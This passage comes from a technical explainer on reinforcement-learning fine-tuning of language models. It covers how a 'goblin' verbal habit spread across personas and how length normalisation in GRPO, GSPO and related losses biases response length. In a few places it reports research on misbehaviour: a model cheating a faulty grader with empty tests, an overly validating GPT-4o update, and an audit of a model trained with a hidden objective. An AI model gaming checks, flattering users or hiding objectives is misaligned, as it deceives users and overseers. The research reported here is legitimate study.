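The figures from actual use were also much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. A uniform change in the odds can therefore explain only part of this pattern. The habit may have spread more easily to styles that resemble Nerdy, or the rewards for those styles may have favoured creatures too.

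Creature words can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, because developers often use responses sampled during reinforcement learning as the examples. OpenAI describes a feedback loop: the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain creature words, those words become more common in new samples, and fine-tuning on the samples makes the model use them even more.

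A model fine-tuned on a random sample of its own responses learns, on average, to mention goblins as often as it already did. The rate rises if the sampled responses mention goblins more often than the model usually does. Suppose 5% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of others mention a goblin, and a developer builds a dataset in which one response in ten is Nerdy, without keeping the personality prompts. Goblins then appear in $0.1\times5\%+0.9\times0.1\%=0.59\%$ of the examples, so the model learns to mention them about six times as often in ordinary conversation. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses could raise the rate further.

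Later reinforcement learning then has more chances to reinforce the word "goblin", because it can do so only in responses that contain it. If 0.1% of responses mention goblins, about 0.8% of groups of eight responses include at least one mention. At a rate of 0.59%, 4.6% of groups do. OpenAI also mentions preference data as a route. If people or models tend to prefer the responses with goblins, a new reward model trained on those choices could learn to favour the word under any prompt.

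OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples could have fed the loop, but OpenAI inferred their effect. It doesn't report how many there were or provide a comparison with a model trained without them.

### Experiments on when a habit spreads

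In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to study the spread in small open models. They generated answers that always included the word "goblin", trained a model on them under one system prompt, and counted mentions under that prompt and others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but it was mostly limited to the training prompt when that prompt described a playful mentor, with a mention rate 62 percentage points higher than under the other prompts.

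Their explanation is that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training that changes this persona should therefore spread to those prompts, while training under a very different persona should spread less. To test this, they measured, before fine-tuning, how far each training prompt shifted the model's internal activations from their default state. Across four habits, a larger shift went with less spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

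By this account, rewarding goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt should have increased them mostly under that prompt. One possible reason they spread further is that OpenAI trains its models in many stages. Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then again under another prompt. The gap in goblin mentions between that second prompt and the rest was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. This is partly because the model already mentioned goblins under every prompt. But the first stage also made a different habit spread more. When the second stage instead taught the model to agree with users' wrong solutions, the gap was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

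The researchers also tried to stop the spread by adding a KL penalty toward the original model, applied only under the default prompt. In a simpler version, called replay, they mixed the original model's responses to the default prompt into the training data. The table shows goblin mentions under "You are a helpful assistant" after training.

| Model | Correction | Mentions under training prompt (%) | Mentions under other prompts (%) |
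|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7 | 5.4 |

Both corrections kept the habit almost entirely within its training prompt, even though neither used any examples from the other prompts.

Another experiment used GRPO on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model wrote its own empty test. After training under a prompt for programmers, Qwen3-4B cheated in 50% of its responses under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. So a behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread to other prompts in reinforcement learning too. The penalty on the default prompt cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt. With this penalty, accuracy under the training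 prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% for the untrained model. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

These results suggest that OpenAI could have limited the spread without knowing about goblins. However, the penalty removed cheating even under the prompt where training rewarded it, so in reinforcement learning the penalty might also weaken a style that a developer wants to keep in one personality.

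### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the training reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, which is strong evidence that the mentions no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

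Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI used the Codex prompt to instruct the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April. It appeared twice in the published prompt.

PC Gamer called this a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5 because the instruction doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again. For later models, removing the reward addresses the cause OpenAI identified. In Northeastern University's *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), Christoph Riedl also blames the way developers reward models, but sees a systemic problem beyond this quirk.

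Filtering out creature words is worthwhile, but it may not remove everything a model can learn from the affected responses, such as the style behind the words. Some experiments have found subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from another model's text even though the text never mentions it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), fine-tuning on paraphrases about unrelated topics raised a model's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and by 18 points even when the content contradicted the preference. The effect may be narrower than this suggests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

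### Habits that a word search would miss

Mentions of goblins were easy to count, but a small sample could miss the increase. Suppose the word originally appeared in 1 response in 10,000. After a rise of 175%, about 275 responses in a million would mention goblins instead of 100, a difference far too large to be chance. A test set of 1,000 responses, however, would most likely contain no goblins before or after the rise. This may be why the increase didn't show up in OpenAI's evaluations, and why people who used the models all day noticed it first.

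The word was also odd enough to remember, and the Nerdy setting gave OpenAI a group of responses to compare with the rest. Even with these advantages, about four months passed after the first count before OpenAI retired the personality.

Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that sentence structures, kinds of humour or ways of arguing could spread in the same way, without a distinctive word that researchers could search for. Even when researchers can find such a pattern automatically, counting it doesn't show whether each use is warranted. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose measuring both how often a pattern appears and how often it is unwarranted. Only a reader who knows the context can judge, for example, whether a contrast between two ideas clarifies a paragraph or adds nothing to it.

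Agreement with the user is harder to judge and can do more harm. Wu and colleagues describe a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively validating. OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals did not detect the problem, and the company rolled the update back in 2025. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. As with the Nerdy reward, the training was supposed to change only the tone, but error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points while scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

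When there is no telltale word, auditors have to examine more than the responses. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and three teams uncovered this objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, questioning the model, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The model also did things it believed reward models rated highly even though training had never reinforced them, so an audit like OpenAI's, which compares the scores of responses from training, could not have traced those behaviors to a reward.

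## Dividing the loss by response length in GRPO

The automatic check in the four-response example does not depend on length, but GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. A token in a long response therefore has less weight than a token in a short one. This is an estimator bias, and it can make wrong answers longer.

### The weight of each token

Before the policy has changed, every probability ratio is 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the gradient of the GRPO objective is then the sum of the scores of all tokens in the group, each weighted by $\hat A_i/(G\,|y_i|)$, where $G=4$ for the four responses.

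| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token | Total over the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.25 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.000625 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.00125 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −1 | −0.0003125 | −0.25 |

The policy gradient contains no such division, so every token here should have a weight of +0.25 or −0.25. Dividing all the weights by the same constant would change only the step size, but dividing by each response's own length changes their relative sizes. Tokens in the short answers get four times the weight of tokens in the long ones, so each token is reinforced more strongly in the short correct answer than in the long correct one, and penalized less in the long wrong answer than in the short wrong one.

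In a simple case, these four responses are the only ones the model can give, and each has its own logit and a probability of 1/4. The true gradient lowers the probabilities of both wrong answers equally, so their average length stays at 500 tokens. With the length divisor, one gradient ascent step of size 100 raises the average length of wrong answers to 514 tokens and lowers the average length of correct answers from 250 to 236. The same step raises the success rate from 50% to 56%, so someone watching only the reward would see nothing wrong.

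### An opening that all four responses share

Responses to the same question often begin with the same words. Fontana and Simoni show that length weights affect these openings in a way that has nothing to do with their quality. The first token of a shared opening has the same score in every response, because the text before it is the same, so the update multiplies that score by the sum of the four weights:

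$$0.0025+0.000625-0.00125-0.0003125=0.0015625$$

The token appears in two correct answers and two wrong ones. With equal weights, the sum would be $0.25\times(1+1-1-1)=0$, but dividing by length means the update makes the token more likely. If the correct answers had 200 and 800 tokens and the wrong ones 100 and 400, the weighted sum would be −0.0015625, and the token would become less likely.

Cancelling these contributions is normally useful. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that comparing responses within a group suppresses what successes and failures share, so the update mostly reinforces what distinguishes them. In its experiments, training on correct responses alone mainly raised the probability of formatting tokens, while GRPO did more to raise the probability of words that connect reasoning steps. Dividing each response's loss by its length makes the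 cancellation incomplete.

But a push of this kind in one group does not by itself create a bias. Other groups will contain other openings, which get their own pushes, and any probability one opening gains is lost by the others. If every opening led to the same mix of lengths and grades, the shared push would only add noise. The gains and losses would cancel on average, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged.

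A bias remains when different openings lead to responses of different lengths. Suppose two openings each lead to a correct answer half the time. Correct answers have 100 tokens and wrong ones 200 after the first opening, compared with 200 and 400 after the second. With advantages of +1 and −1, the average of advantage divided by length is 0.0025 for the first opening and 0.00125 for the second, so training shifts probability to the first, although both succeed equally often. Fontana and Simoni describe this as encouragement to write shorter answers. That is true of this pair, but an opening followed equally often by correct answers of 100 tokens and wrong ones of 800 would average 0.0044 and gain even more, despite having longer answers on average.

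### The same divisor in PPO software

Some PPO implementations also divide the loss by response length. Liu and colleagues found the divisor in all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models that they examined: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The PPO objective sums over the tokens of a response without dividing, and this mismatch between formula and code existed before the GRPO paper came out.

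Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit of dividing the loss by response length came from pretraining. In pretraining, developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length and average the loss over each context, so the average differs from the sum only by a constant factor. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same code weights tokens differently depending on the length of the response.

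The corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, instead of by the response's token count. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that removing the two divisors makes the gradient noisier.

### What happened to length without the divisor

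Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, which means it had only been pretrained. They trained it on questions from MATH and tested it during training on five sets of mathematics problems.

At first, reward and response length rose together in both runs. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The clearest difference was in the wrong answers on the test problems, which were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Accuracy was about the same for both methods.

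The comparison between the runs is better evidence of a length bias than the growth in length alone. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which take longer to work through, so the average wrong answer may lengthen even without a length bias in training. Both runs were subject to this effect. But the experiment removed both divisors at once, and dividing by the standard deviation may also affect length by giving extra weight to very hard questions. The result therefore supports the correction as a whole but doesn't measure the contribution of the length divisor.

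A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, which was originally weak at mathematics. After further pretraining on mathematical text, GRPO increased both its accuracy and the length of its responses. Much of the growth in length disappeared with Dr. GRPO, so the growth under GRPO does not by itself show that the model had learned to reason at length.

A model trained without the divisors also achieved strong results. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, the best result for a model of its size trained this way when they published it in March 2025.

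### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growing responses

These experiments bear on a widely discussed result, the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses throughout training. DeepSeek made the model by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. Many readers took the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work without being taught, and the "aha moments" in which it stopped to reconsider a step strengthened that impression.

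If the length divisor makes wrong answers longer, then growth in length is poor evidence of growing skill, because part of it could come from the divisor rather than from better reasoning. Two of the later projects that reproduced the growth with PPO, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, were among the five implementations whose code divided the loss by length, even though PPO's formula does not. Their results therefore don't rule out the divisor as a cause, as they had seemed to.

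Liu and colleagues also questioned whether self-reflection first appeared during reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its answers already included phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used these phrases more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

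Some of the growth in R1-Zero's response length probably reflected better reasoning, since responses also grew in the Dr. GRPO runs while the reward was rising. But growth that continues after the reward has stopped improving is hard to attribute to better reasoning. Nobody retrained R1-Zero without the divisor, so we don't know how much of its growth the divisor caused.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. During GRPO training of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. When this method used only correct responses, correct and wrong answers stayed close in length.

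Training on wrong answers therefore seems to drive the growth in length, as expected from the weights in the table. But none of these runs removed the divisor, and leaving out the wrong answers also lowered accuracy. Trained without them, the model solved 54% of the test puzzles, compared with 66% when the simpler method used both right and wrong answers and 71% with GRPO. Some of the extra length may have accompanied learning from mistakes.

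### Hard questions and easy questions

Dividing the loss by response length shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, so the net effect on length may depend on how often the model is right. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, sorted geometry problems with diagrams by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. Training on only the hard problems made responses much longer and barely improved accuracy, while training on only the easy ones made responses shorter and improved accuracy.

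Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the length divisor, arguing that hard problems produce more wrong answers. An alternative explanation is that hard problems need more steps, so the reward itself may favour longer solutions.

A small calculation suggests that the divisor could produce at least some of the effect. Suppose correct and wrong answers are each equally likely to have 100 or 400 tokens, so that length is unrelated to correctness, and each of the four kinds of answer has its own logit. After one step of size 100 along the average length-weighted update, using the reward minus its mean, the average length rises from 250 tokens to 253 if the model was right 20% of the time, and falls to 247 if it was right 80% of the time. Without the divisor, it stays at 250 in both cases. These changes are small, but they come from a single step, and training takes hundreds of steps.

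### Measured effects are often small

Some experiments have found little change in length or accuracy. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), wrong answers to the first 100 test questions of GSM8K grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 after GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. That 5% increase could easily be noise, since it is averaged over the wrong answers to only 100 questions. The gap between correct and wrong answers can be much larger on other models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were considerably longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. But wrong answers tend to be longer anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show how much length the divisor added.

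Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. In separate runs, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model only on wrong responses, where the divisor should lengthen answers most, and only on correct responses. They then repeated both runs with Liu and colleagues' loss, which removes the bias. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was slightly lower with this loss, at 33.2% instead of 35.0% for the model trained on wrong responses and 33.7% instead of 34.0% for the model trained on correct ones.

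Mu and colleagues also tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768. If the divisor had made the model trained on wrong responses write much longer answers, the tighter limit should have hurt that model far more than its counterpart trained without the divisor. With the divisor, the score fell by 5.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on AMC 2023, another set of competition problems. Without it, the score fell by 4.9 and 4.2 points. The differences are in the expected direction but small. These models had already learned to write very long answers before reinforcement learning began, and a base model with short answers may have more room to change.

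### When the divisor lowers the success rate

In all these cases, training with the length divisor still improved accuracy. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, October 2026) shows that improvement is not guaranteed. The paper mainly concerns methods that sample one response per question and use the batch's average reward as the baseline. If every response in the batch answers the same question, the batch is equivalent to a GRPO group, except that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, that division would only rescale the update.

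In Schwab's example, a model gives one of three responses: a wrong 100-token answer with probability 0.1, a correct one-token answer with probability 0.1, or a correct 100-token answer with probability 0.8. The average reward is 0.9. The length-weighted value of each response is its reward minus 0.9, divided by its length, which gives −0.009, +0.1 and +0.001. Their probability-weighted average is 0.0099. As in the earlier softmax example, the push on each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its value and that average. The last column shows the probabilities after a step of size 10 along the length-weighted update.

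| Response | Tokens | Reward | Probability before | True gradient | Length-weighted update | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 0 | 0.100 | −0.090 | −0.00189 | 0.103 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | +0.010 | +0.00901 | 0.115 |
| Correct, long | 100 | 1 | 0.800 | +0.080 | −0.00712 | 0.782 |

The success rate falls from 90.0% to 89.7%. The one-token answer's large weight raises the average value far above that of the long correct answer, so the long correct answer's logit falls nearly four times as far as the wrong answer's. The long correct answer loses more probability than the one-token answer gains, and the difference goes to the wrong answer. Noise does not cause this drop, because the calculation uses the average update and the exact average reward as the baseline. The average update has the same harmful direction for any group of two or more responses.

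Schwab also derives the point at which the update becomes harmful. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities of the wrong, short correct and long correct answers, and let $\kappa$ be the length of the two long answers divided by that of the short one. The average update lowers the success rate exactly when

$$Q=y+x(1-x)-y^2-z^2<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa>1+\frac{(1-x)^2+y^2+z^2}{-yQ}$$

In the example, $Q=-0.46$ and the threshold is $1+1.46/0.046\approx32.7$. If the long answers were only 30 times as long as the short one, the update would still help.

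To see how unusual the chosen probabilities were, Schwab checked 1,176 combinations of them at nine length ratios. None produced a harmful update at a ratio of 10 or less, but 3 did at a ratio of 20, 104 at 50, and 156 (13%) at 100. Two correct solutions to the same mathematics problem seldom differ in length by a factor of 20. The responses of an agent that can either reply at once or spend a hundred steps using tools could more easily differ by that much.

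#### Conditions for improvement

A more general result separates the harmless part of the divisor from the part that can do damage. Let $J$ be the success rate, $w=1/|y|$ the inverse length of a response, and $S$ its score. The average length-weighted update is

$$F=c\,\nabla J+J(1-J)\,(C_+-C_-),\qquad c=(1-J)\,\mu_++J\,\mu_-$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average inverse lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $C_+$ and $C_-$ are the covariances between inverse length and score within each class. Because $c$ is positive, the first term points along the true gradient. The update is certain to help when the second term is smaller in size than the first.

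Dividing by length does harm through differences in length among the correct answers, or among the wrong ones. In the example, the harm comes from the two correct answers, one of which is 100 times as long as the other. If all correct answers have one length and all wrong answers another, both covariances are zero and the divisor only changes the size of the step, even if the wrong answers are longer.

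Another guarantee applies to the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its parameters. If training could adjust each response's probability independently, and each response were always right or always wrong, a small natural-gradient step with the divisor would never lower the success rate. A language model doesn't meet the first condition, because all its responses depend on the same parameters. Schwab limits the three-response example to a single parameter and finds that even the natural-gradient update then lowers the success rate.

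#### An early loss and a later lead

An update that starts in a harmful direction can still outperform others by the end of training. Schwab simulated a nine-parameter policy that first chooses among three branches. One branch completes the task immediately and earns the full reward. The other two continue for 50, 100 or 150 steps and earn rewards that depend on later choices. Each run used 8,192 sampled trajectories, and the results are averages over 32 runs.

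The average reward began at 0.855. After 512 trajectories, the policy trained without the divisor had gained 0.021, while the one trained with it had lost 0.004. By the end, the policy trained with the divisor had reached 0.971 and the other 0.955. When the step size was halved or doubled, the policy trained with the divisor still lost reward early and finished ahead. Replacing the baseline with the exact average reward for each type of request changed almost nothing.

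The reversal probably has two causes. First, the shortest branch in this simulation always earns the full reward, so an update that favours brevity eventually leads to a good policy. Second, Schwab matched the step sizes of the two methods only at the start. As one-step responses became more common, their larger weights would have increased the steps of the length-weighted method. The simulation shows that the direction of the first updates can't be used to predict which method will end up better, but it doesn't show that the divisor is beneficial in general.

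### A larger effect in GSPO

The direction in which the divisor changes length can also reverse. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider its effect in GRPO "not very significant" but find a strong one in Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO. Researchers developed GSPO because GRPO could be unstable when training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Instead of a separate probability ratio for every token, GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

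$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The GSPO objective averages $\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)$ over the group, and at first sight it contains no division by length. But the exponent brings the division back in the gradient:

$$\nabla s_i=s_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

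At the first update $s_i=1$, and the token weights are the same as in GRPO.

The difference appears once clipping begins. In GRPO, the total weights of the correct and wrong responses are equal and opposite at any accuracy, as in the four-response table. Clipping individual tokens disturbs this balance only a little, so the pressure towards short correct answers and the pressure towards long wrong ones roughly offset each other. GSPO clips whole responses, which removes many more tokens from the update. It also tends to remove more wrong responses than correct ones, because trainers often set the upper limit on the ratio further from 1 than the lower limit. In the experiments of Liu, Yin and colleagues, clipping removed wrong responses with ratios below 0.998 and correct responses with ratios above 1.0025.

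Correct responses then dominate the update, and the shorter ones among them get more weight per token. If clipping removed both wrong answers from the four-response example, the remaining weights would be +0.0025 for the short correct answer and +0.000625 for the long one, and nothing would offset the push towards shorter responses.

This would explain why two runs with the same settings had different results. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, on science and mathematics questions. Its responses became longer under GRPO and collapsed to a much shorter length under GSPO. Adding a set of harder mathematics problems stopped the collapse even with GSPO, so the data mattered too.

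Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by its length. The factor $|y_i|$ cancels the $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient, so every token in the example again has a weight of +0.25 or −0.25 at the first update. The table compares the two methods on text-only models, with response lengths measured on a validation set.

| Model | Method | Average tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
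|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

On the image model, LUSPO averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues credit the gains to longer responses, which give the model more room to work through a problem. Removing the divisor thus helped here by lengthening responses, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiments it helped by shortening wrong answers.

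LUSPO keeps the exponent in the ratio, and *ReSPO* (2026) describes a second length dependence that this exponent causes. If every token in a response has become 0.1% more likely, $s_i$ is 1.001 however long the response is. But a 100-token response has become about 1.1 times as likely as under the old policy, and a 1,000-token response about 2.7 times as likely. GSPO applies the same correction to both. Removing the exponent would reduce this bias but add much more noise, because the exponent keeps the ratios of long responses from becoming extremely large or small.

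## Other ways to average the loss over tokens

Instead of dividing each response's loss by its own length, a trainer can divide by another quantity. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses token averaging, which sums the loss over every token in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides the summed loss by a constant. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss separately over the tokens of correct responses and the tokens of wrong ones, then combines the two averages, weighting each by the number of responses it covers.

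The table shows the weight of each token in the four-response example under these rules and under GRPO's original sequence averaging. The advantages are +1 and −1 throughout. The constant divisor is 4,000 because there are four responses, each with a limit of 1,000 tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Constant divisor | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
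| Correct, short | 100 | +0.0025 | +0.00067 | +0.00025 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +0.000625 | +0.00067 | +0.00025 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.00125 | −0.00067 | −0.00025 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −0.0003125 | −0.00067 | −0.00025 | −0.0005 |
| Total, correct | 500 | +0.5 | +0.333 | +0.125 | +0.5 |
| Total, wrong | 1,000 | −0.5 | −0.667 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Under token averaging, every token has a weight of 1/1,500. The wrong answers have 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens, so they get two thirds of the total weight, although half the responses are correct. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling and regard it as a bias. But the constant divisor also weights correct and wrong answers 1:2, and its average update is exactly proportional to the true gradient.

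### Why a 1:2 ratio can be unbiased

Dividing by a constant changes only the step size, as the previous section explained. An 800-token answer contributes 800 token scores to the update, but each score averages to zero given the text before it, so extra tokens add noise but don't themselves shift the average update.

Token averaging is slightly biased because a long response increases the total by which its own tokens are divided. Suppose a group has four responses, three of which have 1,125 tokens between them. If the fourth has 100 tokens, each of its tokens has a weight of 1/1,225. If it has 800, each has a weight of 1/1,925. The ratio of these weights is about 1.6, compared with 8 under sequence averaging. With 16 responses per question and the same average length for the other responses, the ratio under token averaging falls to about 1.1, so the bias on any single question nearly disappears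 in large groups.

Token averaging within each group still weights tokens differently across questions. If the responses to one question are ten times as long as those to another, each token in the longer responses gets a tenth of the weight. Dividing by a constant instead gives tokens from both questions the same weight.

### Balanced aggregation

Let $k$ of the $G$ responses be correct, with $N_+$ tokens in total, and let the wrong ones have $N_-$ tokens. Balanced aggregation maximizes

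$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{correct tokens}}\phi_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong tokens}}\phi_{i,t}$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is the clipped PPO term for one token, including its advantage. In the example half the responses are correct, so a correct token weighs $0.5/500=0.001$ and a wrong one $-0.5/1{,}000=-0.0005$. The totals for correct and wrong answers are equal and opposite, as under sequence averaging, but the tokens of a long correct answer now count as much as those of a short one.

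Balanced aggregation has a drawback when all four responses share an opening. Under token averaging or a constant divisor, the opening's weights cancel exactly. Under balanced aggregation they add up to $2\times0.001-2\times0.0005=+0.001$, so training on this group makes the opening more likely even though it led to as many wrong answers as correct ones.

Huang and colleagues compared sequence averaging, token averaging and balanced aggregation, leaving the rest of the DAPO algorithm unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps with 16 responses per question. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Peak accuracy is the highest a run reached during training, and final accuracy is its accuracy at the last step.

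| Model and training problems | Sequence, peak (%) | Token, peak (%) | Balanced, peak (%) | Sequence, final (%) | Token, final (%) | Balanced, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 | 35.4 | 34.2 | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

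Peak accuracy hardly differs between the rules. Averaged over the four settings, it is 41.9% for sequence averaging, 42.1% for token averaging and 42.2% for balanced aggregation. Final accuracy differs more, at 39.3%, 38.4% and 40.2% respectively. It is the fairer measure, because taking the best of many noisy checkpoints favours the run that fluctuates most.

Balanced aggregation was not always best. On DAPO-17k, sequence averaging had a higher peak accuracy than balanced aggregation for Qwen3-1.7B and a higher final accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Polaris, token averaging had the highest peak for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Huang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of eight samples was correct. By this measure, balanced aggregation was the worst of the three for Qwen3-1.7B at the end of training on Polaris, at 55.5% compared with 57.3% for sequence averaging. Across both measures,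 at the peak and at the end of training, balanced aggregation was best in 10 of 16 comparisons. Most of the margins are under one percentage point, and without repeated runs it is hard to know which would hold with a different random seed.

#### Two quantities that may decide the winner

Huang and colleagues propose that two properties of the responses determine which of the older rules works better. The first is how much response lengths vary, measured by their standard deviation divided by their mean. When this is large, sequence averaging gives very different weights to tokens in long and short responses. The second is the gap in length between wrong and correct answers, which unbalances their total contributions to the loss under token averaging. Token averaging should therefore do better when lengths vary a lot and the gap is small, and sequence averaging should do better when lengths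 vary little and the gap is large.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more variable response lengths and generally a smaller gap, and token averaging reached a higher peak than sequence averaging on both datasets. Qwen3-1.7B had less variable lengths and a larger gap, and sequence averaging ended ahead on both. These results fit the rule, but two others don't. Sequence averaging also ended ahead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k, and token averaging had the higher peak for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. Two models are weak evidence for a rule with two variables, particularly since they also differ in size, pretraining and maximum response length.

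A high policy-gradient loss is weak evidence that token averaging harms training. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss stayed far above zero with token averaging and close to zero with the other rules. At the first update every probability ratio is 1, so the loss is the negative of the sum of the token weights. In the four-response example, it is +1/3 under token averaging and 0 under sequence averaging or balanced aggregation. A positive loss therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it doesn't show that token averaging harmed training. Token averaging also reached the higher peaks on this model.

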